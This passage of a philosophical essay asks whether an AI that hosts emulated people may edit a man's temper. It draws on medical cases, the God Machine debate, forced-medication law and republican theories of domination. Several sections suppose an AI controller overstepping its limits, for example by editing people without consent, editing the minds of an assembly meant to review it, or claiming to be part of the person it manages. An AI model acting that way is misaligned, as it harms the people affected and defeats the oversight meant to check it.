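Tomas's disapproval would be much stronger evidence than his approval. If the AI had made him calmer and more contented and he still wanted his temper back, he would be objecting despite the edit. A controller should therefore act on an edited person's complaints more readily than it relies on their thanks.

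### The patient who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who became manic because of stimulation from electrodes implanted in his brain three years earlier to treat severe Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting between the two. His Dutch medical team had to decide which state he should be in when he chose between them.

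He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, clear-minded but barely able to move, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move around and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward. They turned the stimulator back on, and he was legally committed, as he had wished.

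Only one of his two states was competent, so it was fairly clear which should decide. It would have been wrong to ask the manic man and count his enthusiasm as approval. The case also shows that a competent person can knowingly choose to become less competent, so we shouldn't assume that a clear-headed Tomas would prefer whichever state has the better judgement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later used the case to discuss how brain stimulation can affect a patient's identity.

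A person's competence does not always settle whether to rely on their choice. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes an imagined patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She passes the legal test of capacity in both states. Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask such patients twice, once in each state. If the answers match, the stimulation probably didn't determine the choice. If they differ, the doctors have more work to do before relying on either answer.

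Tomas is more like Ruth than like the Dutch patient, because he would be competent both with his temper and without it. An AI could also switch him between those states more cleanly than a doctor can switch a patient with stimulation. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects of stimulation can take hours to fade and that the electrodes leave permanent scars, whereas a saved state stays exactly as it was.

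### A saved state with a veto

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. The AI would save Tomas before the first edit and let the edited Tomas live for a while. It would then start the saved Tomas, who could watch how the edited Tomas lived, talk to him and decide whether to keep the edit.

This would deal with two of the problems above. The reviewer would compare the latest version with the original rather than with last week's version, so he would see the combined effect of fourteen small edits instead of judging each one separately. He would also judge by standards that the edits had not changed. But he would be a reliable reviewer only if the AI had left the saved state alone and let him see the bad days as well as the good ones.

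The review would also mean that two men exist at once, both continuous with the original Tomas. If the reviewer vetoes the edit and the AI restores the saved state, the edited man loses everything he has lived through since, perhaps against his will. If the reviewer approves, the reviewer has to stop, unless the AI lets both continue as separate people. On Parfit's view, either outcome is less bad than an ordinary death, because someone with most of the same psychological links goes on. It would still be better to keep the trial short and to agree with Tomas beforehand on what will happen to each man.

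### Whether the earlier self knows enough to judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for any such reviewer in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as when someone who has only ever seen black and white first sees red. Some also change what people care about most. Paul's best-known illustration is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires say they love it, and that you can't understand what it is like while you are human. You can't work out how good the new life would be for you, because you don't know what it is like. You also can't simply trust your friends, because they now have the tastes of vampires. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure.

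The edited Tomas is like the vampires. He can tell the saved Tomas that life is better without the temper, but the edit may have produced that opinion. The saved Tomas is like the human who has never been a vampire. If he vetoes the edit, he may be rejecting a life he doesn't understand, and he can't learn how it feels by watching recordings of it.

The objection is weaker for some edits than for others. Tomas already knows what it is like to be calm, since he is calm on most mornings, but he doesn't know what it is like to be insulted and not mind. That gap is fairly small, and he could fill some of it by imagining a good day. He would find it much harder to imagine looking back on his whole life with different values.

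The Dutch patient's case suggests a way to close the gap, because he had experienced both conditions before he chose. Tomas could do the same if he agreed to a trial in which the AI weakened his temper for, say, three months and then restored it. Unlike returning to a saved state, this would leave his memories of the trial intact. It would also avoid creating a second man. He could then recall both the insult that hadn't bothered him and the friend he had failed to defend. Restoring only the temper might be difficult if the edit and the new memories involved the same synapses, so someone should check that his temper was the same as before the trial.

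The AI should ask Tomas both during the trial and after it, as Meier and D'Sa would ask Ruth. If he wants the edit both times, his answer is about as trustworthy as such an answer can be. If he wants it only while he is calm, the Tomas with his own temper should decide, because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong acceptance. He can try again next year, whereas a permanent edit might remove his wish to go back. This rule would sometimes leave a man with a fault he would have been happier without. The unedited Tomas should not have priority if he cannot judge at all, as when a fault in the scan has left him in terror.

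A trial would work less well for a change to Tomas's values. After the AI restored his old values, he might remember being ashamed of his anger but no longer see why, much as people remember an old infatuation. His edited self would have accepted the new values and his restored self would reject them, each judging by the values it held at the time, so asking both would not show which was right. That is a reason to leave such changes to argument and experience, which let him keep judging the changes as they happen.

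A saved state's veto should also expire. The review has to happen early, because the edited Tomas has more to lose as time passes. After a month, he would lose little if the review went against him. After ten years, he may have a marriage and friends who have never seen him lose his temper. A man started from the file saved before the edit would know almost nothing about that life, and would have no better claim to end it than any other earlier self has to overrule a competent later one.

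## Changing a person to protect others

The AI might also have reason to edit Tomas to protect other people, since he once put a man in hospital and could do it again. Mill allowed society to use power over people to prevent harm to others, so Tomas's refusal doesn't settle the matter if somebody else would get hurt. But the AI would still have to show that keeping others safe requires editing his mind, when it could physically restrain him instead.

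### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Savulescu and Persson think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

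Their main argument concerns the victims. The law already forbids and punishes murder, but the machine would make it impossible. Savulescu and Persson, quoted by Specker and colleagues, say that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) recall Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who describes two parents' cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires such suffering.

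They also argue that people who never plan a grave wrong, which is most people, would lose very little, because the God Machine would never act on them. They support this with a case adapted from Harry Frankfurt, in which you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision if you had started to decide otherwise, but it never had to act. You couldn't have decided wrongly, yet you reasoned exactly as someone without the mechanism would have, and you seem to deserve the same praise. If so, responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision, not on what would have happened otherwise.

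Frankfurt's case involves a mechanism that never has to intervene, so it can't justify what the machine does when it alters a would-be murderer. Only the argument about victims could justify that, and Tomas might well be one of the people the machine altered.

*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible, because intentions depend on beliefs and desires. If it removed Tomas's decision to hit someone but left his rage and his belief that the man deserved it, his sudden change of mind would make no sense to him. If it removed those too, it would change much more than a decision. The same paper argues that nobody could justifiably praise anyone, including themselves, for refraining from a grave wrong. Tomas might walk away from a fight and never know whether he had controlled himself or the machine had changed his decision. Both problems would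 disappear if the machine stopped his arm and left his decision alone.

### What the freedom to do wrong is worth

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, takes his objection from *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still fail to do it. If a machine removed that ability, good behaviour would no longer be a choice, and he sees no virtue in behaviour that people can't avoid.

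Persson and Savulescu reply with the example of a person who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. They think this person stays freely, because the lock played no part in the decision. Harris says the machine would break the link between "ought" and "can". They answer that the link requires only that people can do what they ought to do, and everyone under the machine can still refrain from murder.

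Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with three cases in which he thinks a person loses something by losing a freedom they never try to use. Someone secretly cancels your passport, and you die without having tried to travel. A seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills that he never takes. The machine deletes Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again.

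Harris is probably right about that, but his examples are freedoms to travel, to speak a language and to decide about one's own death. They don't show that the freedom to torture somebody is worth much. Persson and Savulescu think any value it has is tiny compared with the harm to the victim. Harris also objects that people under the machine couldn't learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could learn from smaller mistakes. When he compares life under the machine to slavery, they point out that laws restrict everyone and that nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves.

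Another of Harris's worries applies more directly to an AI controller. A machine that could recognise grave wrongs would have to think for itself, and it might conclude that it should do something monstrous. He imagines it deciding that sight leads people into temptation and making all future children blind. This is a reason to fear unchecked power even if the freedom to do wrong has little value.

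In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) distinguishes freedom of action from freedom of choice, which Harris conflates. In *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition a violent man called Alex to become too nauseous to act whenever he starts to form a violent intention. Pugh thinks this restricts Alex's freedom of action, because he can still choose violence but can't carry it out. A treatment that changed his emotions so that he never chose violence would restrict his freedom of choice. Blocking Tomas's blow is like Alex's treatment without the nausea, while weakening Tomas's temper is like changing Alex's emotions.

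Pugh then finds the most consistent version of Harris's objection in Aristotle, who thought that a flourishing life requires acting virtuously, not merely having a good character. Under the God Machine, the intended victim survives whatever the would-be killer decides. Nobody's decision about killing changes what happens, so the machine might deprive even the gentlest people of part of a good life. But perhaps people need to control only whether they or the machine prevents the killing, and they would keep that control. Victims also have lives to live, and Aristotle thought that flourishing requires things such as friends, which violent people can take away.

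Pugh ends with a dilemma for anyone who opposes compulsory changes because they restrict freedom. That freedom must be valuable enough to outweigh preventing serious harm, but the more valuable it is, the harder it is to accept other practices that seem to restrict it. For example, a naval prison once painted its holding cells a shade of pink that researchers thought would reduce aggression. If pink walls and a calming drug restrict the same freedom, and that freedom is extremely valuable, then painting the cells was a serious wrong.

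Tomas can avoid this dilemma because his objection to the edit doesn't depend on a freedom to hit people. He has little claim to that freedom, and the AI may stop him from using it. The edit would also take away the anger he feels when someone cheats a friend. Harris, drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, makes the related point that a decent moral life may require strong hostile feelings, for instance towards someone who tortures a person we love, and that a treatment for aggression might weaken those as well. The God Machine intervenes at the last moment to stop a single act, whereas a change of temperament would affect Tomas even on days when he wasn't going to hurt anyone.

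### Necessity and proportionality

Ligthart explains that under European human rights law, the state may usually infringe the right to mental integrity if the infringement has a proper basis in law and is necessary for, and proportionate to, a legitimate aim. Preventing crime and protecting other people's rights are legitimate aims. Courts can apply this test without deciding what freedom is worth in general.

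A measure is necessary if nothing milder would achieve the aim. It is proportionate if the aim is important enough to justify what the measure does to the person. If brain surgery were the only way to stop a man from shoplifting, it would be necessary but disproportionate, and no court should order it.

A more severe infringement needs stronger reasons to justify it. Ligthart argues that directness adds to severity because people have less control over how direct interventions affect them. Holding Tomas's arm still for two seconds would therefore need much less justification than altering how he reacts to insults for the rest of his life.

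### Forced medication: Harper and Sell

American courts have applied similar ideas to prisoners who refuse psychiatric drugs. Walter Harper, imprisoned for robbery, assaulted two nurses while on parole and later refused antipsychotic medication. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may medicate a prisoner against his will if he has a serious mental illness and is dangerous to himself or others, and if the treatment is in his medical interest. Burlington (1991) notes in *When Can Mentally Ill Inmates Be Medicated Against Their Will* that the state doesn't first have to show that the prisoner is incompetent to consent.

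This is probably the closest legal precedent for editing a competent Tomas to protect others. But the prisoner had to be seriously ill and likely to benefit, as well as dangerous to others, so the ruling doesn't cover a healthy man whose guards would find him easier to manage on drugs.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned Charles Sell, a former dentist charged with fraud and later with attempted murder. A judge found him too ill to stand trial, and he refused antipsychotic drugs. The psychiatrist who reviewed his case thought he might be dangerous outside but not necessarily in prison. After Sell suggested to a nurse that he was in love with her and said he couldn't help it, staff moved him to a locked cell, and a magistrate found him dangerous even in prison. A higher judge rejected that finding, noting that Sell was back on an open ward. That judge considered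 only the danger to Sell and the people around him "in his institutional context", and an appeals court agreed that there wasn't enough evidence of such danger.

A controller should judge Tomas's dangerousness in the same way. If he lives in a virtual world where the AI can stop him from hitting anyone, the harm he might do in a crowded bar with nothing to stop him is no reason to edit him.

Since nobody had shown that Sell was dangerous in custody, the government had to rely on its interest in putting him on trial. The Supreme Court allowed forced medication for that purpose only if a court made four findings, which PsychRights (2005), a group that campaigns against forced psychiatric treatment, lists. The drugs also had to be unlikely to make the trial unfair. The lower courts hadn't established all this, so the Supreme Court threw out the order to medicate him. The four findings are a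 useful test of the temper edit, although the Court wrote them for trials.

| What a court must find | Whether it holds for weakening Tomas's temper |
|---|---|
| Important public interests are at stake | Yes, if he would otherwise seriously injure someone |
| The treatment will significantly further those interests | Probably, though nobody has tried such an edit |
| Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to do about as well | No, because the AI can block the blow |
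| The treatment is medically appropriate | Doubtful, because a bad temper is not in itself an illness |

The Court thought that forced medication on these grounds might be rare. Critics say it has since become routine, partly because the test favours the government. A controller that judged its own cases would probably make exceptions even more often.

### Compulsory brain interventions for offenders

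Some researchers hope to reduce reoffending by acting on the brain. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, review studies in which weak electrical currents applied to the head reduced aggression in people with addiction or borderline personality disorder. They also consulted 16 people in the Netherlands through focus groups and an interview, including clinicians, ethicists and two people with personal experience, and found support for cautious optimism. Haveman and colleagues think the treatment needs more research, and that methods that intrude little on the body may still interfere seriously with the mind.

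People who favour compulsory treatment often appeal to consistency, pointing out that prison changes prisoners' minds too, yet few people think it violates a right to mental integrity. Ligthart doubts that Birks and Buyx's distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects will be much use in law. A state can justify an infringement only by pointing to the aim it was pursuing, so justified infringements normally have to be intentional. And if the right covered only intended effects, it wouldn't protect a man who became depressed as a side effect of drugs that a court had ordered to lower his sex drive. But consistency could equally be a reason to object to what prisons do to people's minds.

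Preventive detention is a harder case. Pugh notes that some people defend keeping offenders locked up after a full sentence solely because they are likely to reoffend. If a state may hold a man for years for that reason, it seems perverse to refuse him a mild treatment that would let him go home. Haveman and colleagues report an argument that prisoners may even have a right to such treatment as part of their rehabilitation, but they also report doubts about whether anyone consents freely when agreeing means a lighter punishment.

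Much depends on whether the state could have justified detaining the prisoner if it had offered no treatment. If it could, the offer gives him an option he would otherwise lack. If the state keeps him locked up to make him agree, the offer is a threat. An AI could make the same threat by confining Tomas to a small room and offering to let him out if he accepts the edit.

### Crime on and off ADHD medication

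In *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (2012), Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a drug acting on the brain can reduce crime. They used Swedish national registers to track when 25,656 people diagnosed with ADHD received medication for it and when they committed crimes, from 2006 to 2009. They compared each person's medicated periods with that person's unmedicated ones, so lasting differences between people, such as genes or upbringing, couldn't explain the result.

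During medicated periods, the crime rate was 32% lower for men and 41% lower for women. When the researchers varied which types of drug and crime they counted, the reduction for men ranged from 17% to 46%.

Comparing people with themselves doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone may start medication the month they find a job and stop during a crisis, which would make the drug look effective even if it did nothing. The researchers didn't assign anyone to take or go without the drug, so they couldn't rule this out.

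The study has further limits as evidence for compulsion. It followed people receiving ordinary prescriptions, and a man who resents being drugged might respond differently. The drugs treat a diagnosed condition and have to be taken regularly, whereas the AI is considering a permanent change to a healthy man's character. And if the drugs caused the whole difference, men who would have committed 100 crimes without them would still have committed 68. Blocking Tomas's blows could prevent nearly all of his violence without changing his temper. The Swedish figures are a good reason to offer people treatment, but a much weaker reason to impose it.

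### Emulated people with extra powers

Some emulated people could become far more dangerous than any living person, even though they have so far seemed easier to restrain than anyone else. *3. Uploading* (Dearnaley, 2023) warns that a copied human mind, or upload, would have human values, as Stalin did, without necessarily caring about other humans. Society uses laws and police to control people of ordinary ability, and even then many crimes go unsolved. But an upload might think much faster than those around it, make copies of itself, merge what the copies had learned and keep improving its own mind. If an upload with Stalin's morals outpaced all others in this way, everyone else would be in danger, including the other uploads.

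Dearnaley thinks society would have to forbid most of these powers or attach conditions to them. An enhanced upload might have to give up its mental privacy, accept modification that made it care more about other people, or live under the close supervision of a more intelligent AI aligned with everyone's interests. At the very least, he wants a long list of rules and an AI legal system able to enforce them. He thinks making a human mind that selfless would be technically harder than building a trustworthy AI, and that persuading every upload to accept the change would be a political nightmare. One reader of the essay suggested editing and controlling an upload to give humanity a safe AI, which the reader called dystopian but would accept if humanity's survival were at stake.

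An emulation would have to meet these conditions only to get extra powers. A state can refuse a pilot's licence to someone with uncontrolled seizures without forcing them to have brain surgery. If Tomas asked to run at a thousand times normal speed with ten thousand copies of himself, the people who shared his network could reasonably refuse unless he accepted supervision. He could turn down the conditions, leave his temper unaltered and live at normal speed. With one virtual body and no special access, he would be no more dangerous than he was when he was alive.

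A requirement to be modified could still become compulsion in practice. If every job went to people running at high speed, an emulated person who had to pay for computing time might need enhancement to survive. Society would then have to support people who refused, or set conditions that didn't alter their minds. Of the options Dearnaley lists, supervision usually leaves more of the person intact than modification does, because a supervised person can still think the rules are wrong and argue for changing them.

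### Containing a person without editing them

Anyone who can edit an emulated person controls the machine that person runs on, so they can usually also pause the person, slow them down, cut their network connection or refuse to copy them. An edit to protect others will therefore rarely pass the test of necessity.

Virtual worlds offer protections that no prison has. The AI could let Tomas's fist pass harmlessly through its target, or let anyone who was afraid of him become unreachable. Unlike the God Machine, which has to watch everybody's mind all the time, the AI could do this without reading his thoughts, because it would only need to monitor the signals from his emulated brain to his body.

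Containment can also be wrong. Emma, the emulation whose makers tested her for millions of years, was innocent, so Bradley and Saad count her confinement among the wrongs done to her. Tomas would have the same complaint if the AI locked him up because of what he might do. Containment could also fail if he talked a visitor into releasing him or had copies on computers that the AI doesn't control, though the AI couldn't edit those copies either.

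The case for an edit is strongest when someone is so dangerous that the only other way to keep people safe is to isolate him for life. Most people might prefer a modest change in temper over centuries alone, and the AI should offer it. If a competent person still chose isolation, other people would be just as safe, so their safety couldn't justify overruling him. The computing power needed to isolate him wouldn't justify it either. Prisons are expensive too, and that doesn't entitle governments to save money by operating on prisoners' brains.

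A controller may reply that it must set such scruples aside when the alternative is a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad consider several versions of this lesser-evil defence, in which a company claims that treating emulations carefully would let a less ethical rival win the race to build them, put humanity at risk, or delay enormous benefits. They answer that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the sake of their own group, so we should start out sceptical of such claims. The argument about rivals is also partly self-fulfilling, because if every company acts on it, every company will have a ruthless rival.

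They are just as doubtful about self-defence. Destroying an emulation because it might one day cause a disaster is like assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their skills. If the emulation is more dangerous than a scientist, its makers are responsible, since they created it knowing the risk. Likewise, an AI that put Tomas in a powerful robotic body couldn't cite his strength as a reason to edit him when it could give him a weaker body instead.

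Bradley and Saad leave open whether such treatment could ever be justified. Suppose a man is seconds from releasing a deadly virus, the command to pause him has failed, and he can now be stopped only by changing the parameters that drive his anger. Few people would object to the AI making that change. But the AI would have to prove afterwards that the pause had failed, and it should undo the change as soon as it could contain him another way.

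### Ninety-nine right and ninety-nine wrong

The God Machine never makes a mistake about who will commit murder, but a real controller would. Suppose an AI holds 10,000 emulated people, of whom 100 would do grave harm if nobody intervened. Its test flags 99% of the dangerous people and clears 99% of the harmless ones, so it flags 99 dangerous people and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Half of the people it flags would not have done grave harm, even though the test is 99% accurate.

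The result is worse when dangerous people are rarer or the test is weaker:

| Dangerous people among 10,000 | Accuracy of the test for each group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 75% | 75 | 2,475 | 97% |

Today's tools for predicting reoffending are 65–75% accurate, according to Haveman and colleagues, and some studies that added brain measurements reached about 82%. These figures aren't exactly comparable to the accuracies in the table, and far more than 1% of people with convictions reoffend. But Haveman and colleagues also warn that the tools describe groups better than individuals. If three in ten people with a certain score will reoffend, the score can't be used to identify which ones.

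If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, retesting the 198 flagged people would leave about 98 dangerous people and one harmless one. But whatever misled the AI the first time, such as a habit of violent daydreaming, might well mislead it again. The AI could instead put copies of each suspect through staged provocations, but the copies would be people too, and the AI would be deceiving and discarding them.

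The AI can usually prevent the harm without editing anyone, and mistakes are easier to correct when it contains people than when it edits them. A harmless woman who spends a month under restrictions can protest, win her case and get an apology. If the AI edits her instead, she may never find out, and her peaceful life afterwards will look like proof that the edit worked. If each of the 99 dangerous people would otherwise kill someone, some people would still accept editing all 198, including the 99 harmless ones, to save 99 lives. That might be defensible if the edits were mild and nothing else would work.

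The AI can avoid most of these errors by waiting until Tomas starts to throw a punch. By then it has very little left to predict, whereas acting earlier requires predicting what he will do over many years. Societies sometimes lock people up in advance because police can't be present at every fight, but an AI that runs the world Tomas lives in is always present.

### The decision about Tomas

While Tomas is stored, he can't hurt anyone, so the safety of others gives the AI no reason to edit his file before waking him. Once he is running, the AI may, without his consent, block a punch that is about to injure someone, because the other person's claim not to be hit outweighs his interest in landing it. The AI should tell him what it did. It should also treat him as it would any other man with his record, rather than confine him in advance because it can see his temper in the file.

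If an emulated man keeps attacking people, the AI may restrict where he goes and whom he meets for as long as the danger lasts. It may also offer to weaken his temper as an alternative, provided it would have imposed the same restrictions if the edit were impossible. He might accept, perhaps because he is tired of apologising. If he refuses, the restrictions stay in place and keep other people safe, so the AI has no grounds for altering his mind without his consent.

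Protecting others is an even weaker reason for the deeper edits. Erasing Tomas's memory of the night he put a man in hospital would remove part of his regret and could make him more dangerous. Making him ashamed of all his anger might prevent some violence, but it might also stop him from stepping in when someone else was being attacked.

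## Limiting the power of the controller

Even if an AI respected every limit described so far and never edited Tomas without a good reason, it could change its policy tomorrow, and he couldn't stop it. Some political philosophers think being at another's mercy in this way makes a person unfree, however well the other treats them. If these philosophers are right, someone has to limit the AI's power to make edits, as well as decide which edits are permissible.

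### The doorkeeper and the kindly master

Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. You can walk through whichever door you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. Roman republicans likewise held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, even if he lived for years without interference. Pettit calls this dependence on another's will domination, and he defines freedom as its absence.

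On this view, one party dominates another if it has arbitrary, meaning uncontrolled, power to interfere in the other's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. His life improves, but the master has as much power over him as before. Similarly, Tomas could learn what annoys the AI and avoid mentioning it.

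Power that the affected person controls isn't domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he is following her instructions. If Tomas had told the AI to pause him whenever he was about to hit someone, and could cancel this with a day's notice, the AI wouldn't dominate him by pausing him.

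Some philosophers think power is sufficiently controlled if well-known rules reliably bind the powerful party. Others think the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. A company that edited everyone whose temper exceeded a published limit might satisfy the rules-based view, but Tomas would have had no say in setting the limit. For power over minds, the more demanding view seems right, because knowing that an edit is coming doesn't help someone who can't prevent it.

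Critics object that non-domination is just an obscure term for security against interference. Republicans reply that a very kind master can provide that security, and that they aim to reduce the master's power. The objection is strongest when the master could never stop being kind.

### The idle God Machine and the assembly

Savulescu and Persson argued that the God Machine, which changes people's minds when they are about to commit grave wrongs, does not reduce the freedom of people who never plan such wrongs. Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry?* uses Pettit's idea to reply that the machine makes everyone unfree even when it is not intervening. The techniques that stop a murderer could control anyone's motives for any purpose, so everyone would depend on the machine not to use them that way.

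The Frankfurt case doesn't answer this, because people can be responsible for what they do while in someone else's power. The case suggests that people can deserve praise for a decision even if an idle mechanism would have forced it on them had they not made it themselves. A slave can also deserve praise for an act of kindness that his master would otherwise have ordered, but he is still in his master's power.

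Sparrow also expects people to misuse such technology, because it would probably be easier to make citizens docile than to make them act for the right reasons. We would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect one another's rights before trusting a government with it. He thinks that if we had those, we might not need the technology.

Harris asked how anyone would regulate or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and if people began committing some permitted act much more often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. This also partly answers Sparrow, since citizens would have some control over the power they live under.

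But Persson and Savulescu limit the assembly's power. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would stay permanently on a black list, and others on a white list. If members were about to move any of these acts off its list, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, and cite Hitler's rise in 1933.

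Pettit also wants to put some things beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. He thinks no group should be able to vote others out of an equal share of power, and that changing basic liberties might require a supermajority in a referendum. The machine's method is therefore a bigger problem than its permanent lists. When a court strikes down a law, the legislators have already argued and voted, everyone can see the conflict, and they can campaign to change the constitution. The God Machine would presumably alter legislators' minds, as it does murderers' minds, and the public might never learn that its representatives had been about to disagree with the machine.

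This would be disastrous if a list were wrong. Suppose a list written before anyone had emulated a human permanently permitted people to wipe their own computers. Decades later, the assembly might realise that wiping some computers kills people, and the machine would stop it from acting on this. Requiring a second vote after the next election would protect against a sudden panic without interfering with anyone's mind.

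An assembly that reviewed Tomas's AI would face a similar danger if its members were emulated people running on the AI's own hardware, because the AI could edit their minds.

### Whether the AI itself can wrong Tomas

On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate someone. A mountain may block your way, but it has no will for you to depend on. If the AI is merely a tool, the company behind it dominates Tomas. If that company no longer exists, perhaps nobody dominates him.

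In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) consider a similar question about brain implants that read a patient's brain activity and adjust their own stimulation. They imagine a patient with depression who agrees to an implant that will steady her mood by acting on the same serotonin system as her earlier medication. After several months of learning, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode never develops, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

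X knew the implant would adapt, but Tesink and colleagues doubt that she agreed to this. They compare the implant to a surgeon who has permission for one operation but also performs another. By the same reasoning, a clause letting the AI adjust Tomas "as needed" wouldn't cover every adjustment the AI might invent.

It is less clear who infringed X's right. The designer's control over the algorithm shrank with each new piece of data. The doctor didn't choose the stimulation and may have learned about it only afterwards. Tesink and colleagues suggest that the implant itself might have infringed the right, if it is a moral agent. They assume a minimal standard under which a moral agent needs only to act without another's direct control, interact with its surroundings and adapt. They acknowledge that many philosophers also require consciousness.

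They separate infringing a right from being to blame for it. An implant might infringe a right without being capable of guilt, while a doctor who knew what was happening and left it switched on could be complicit. An infringement is also a reason to stop the interference at once, before anyone has settled who is responsible.

An AI able to run and edit Tomas would easily meet the minimal standard. But if the stricter philosophers are right, it may be no more capable of infringing his rights than lightning is. Even then, a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for editing people by giving the job to a system too complicated for it to predict. Anyone who gives an AI this power should answer for how the AI uses it, whether or not the AI is also a wrongdoer. If no one responsible for the AI remains, treating the AI as the infringer at least gives others a reason to stop it and undo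 the edit.

Tesink and colleagues also consider whether an implant could become so involved in a patient's decisions that the two were a single agent. If so, the implant couldn't infringe her rights, because people don't ordinarily hold rights against themselves. On a hybrid view, the two sometimes act as one agent and sometimes separately, and it may be hard to tell which.

A controller could exploit the view that Tomas and the AI managing his thoughts are a single agent. The more completely the AI managed his thoughts, the stronger its case for being part of him, and the fewer rights he would have against it. It would be safer to ask whether he can switch the AI off and whether it has aims of its own, and to treat it as a separate agent if it keeps adjusting him after he objects.

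### One host or several

Chomanski sees the vulnerability of emulated people as mainly an institutional problem. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar change their personality or kill them at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always does what justice requires, and nobody needs to vet or monitor him. If everyone enjoys cruelty, he must refuse, and inspectors wouldn't help because they would be cruel too. In the real world, the people who make and enforce the rules are about as selfish and ignorant as the people they supervise.

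Chomanski doubts most of the familiar remedies. Interest groups could capture a system of licences for creating emulations. Several studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics boards protect experimental subjects. Sandberg proposed that emulated people should own their hardware, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant chips, but someone would have to enforce that ownership. Republican political theorists would let citizens contest bad policies, but Chomanski replies that most voters know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

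He prefers competition, in which emulated people could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them. Each agency would have a reason to look for abuse elsewhere, perhaps by monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories, because every mistreated person would be a potential customer. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. Someone who expected to be the same person as their emulation could sign up with an agency before being scanned, as Tomas might have done.

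Being able to leave would make Tomas much less vulnerable. But Chomanski judges public bodies by their records, and protection agencies for emulated people have none. He also calls his own proposals schematic.

A more serious worry is that competition may reward compliant minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution among digital minds would favour whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run. An employer could produce a consenting majority by copying one willing worker, and competition could do the same without anyone planning it. If one emulated person in a thousand let hosts edit and copy them freely, and their numbers doubled every month while the other 999 people never copied themselves, the compliant would be a majority within ten months. The 999 would then compete for work with people who accept almost anything, and hosts would design their services for the majority.

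Hosts might also charge calm people less because they are cheaper to manage. If Tomas could barely afford his computing time, the discount could pressure him into the edit. To prevent this, hosts would need common rules that limited copying, banned discounts for accepting edits and guaranteed everyone some computing time. Somebody would have to enforce those rules, which brings back Chomanski's worry about enforcers. But a regulator that can only fine hosts has far less power over Tomas than a single host that can rewrite him. Having several hosts under common rules is better than either a monopoly or an open market.

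### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest that a digital mind with full access could inspect the hardware, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. If the inspector were itself a person, it would have to consent to losing those memories.

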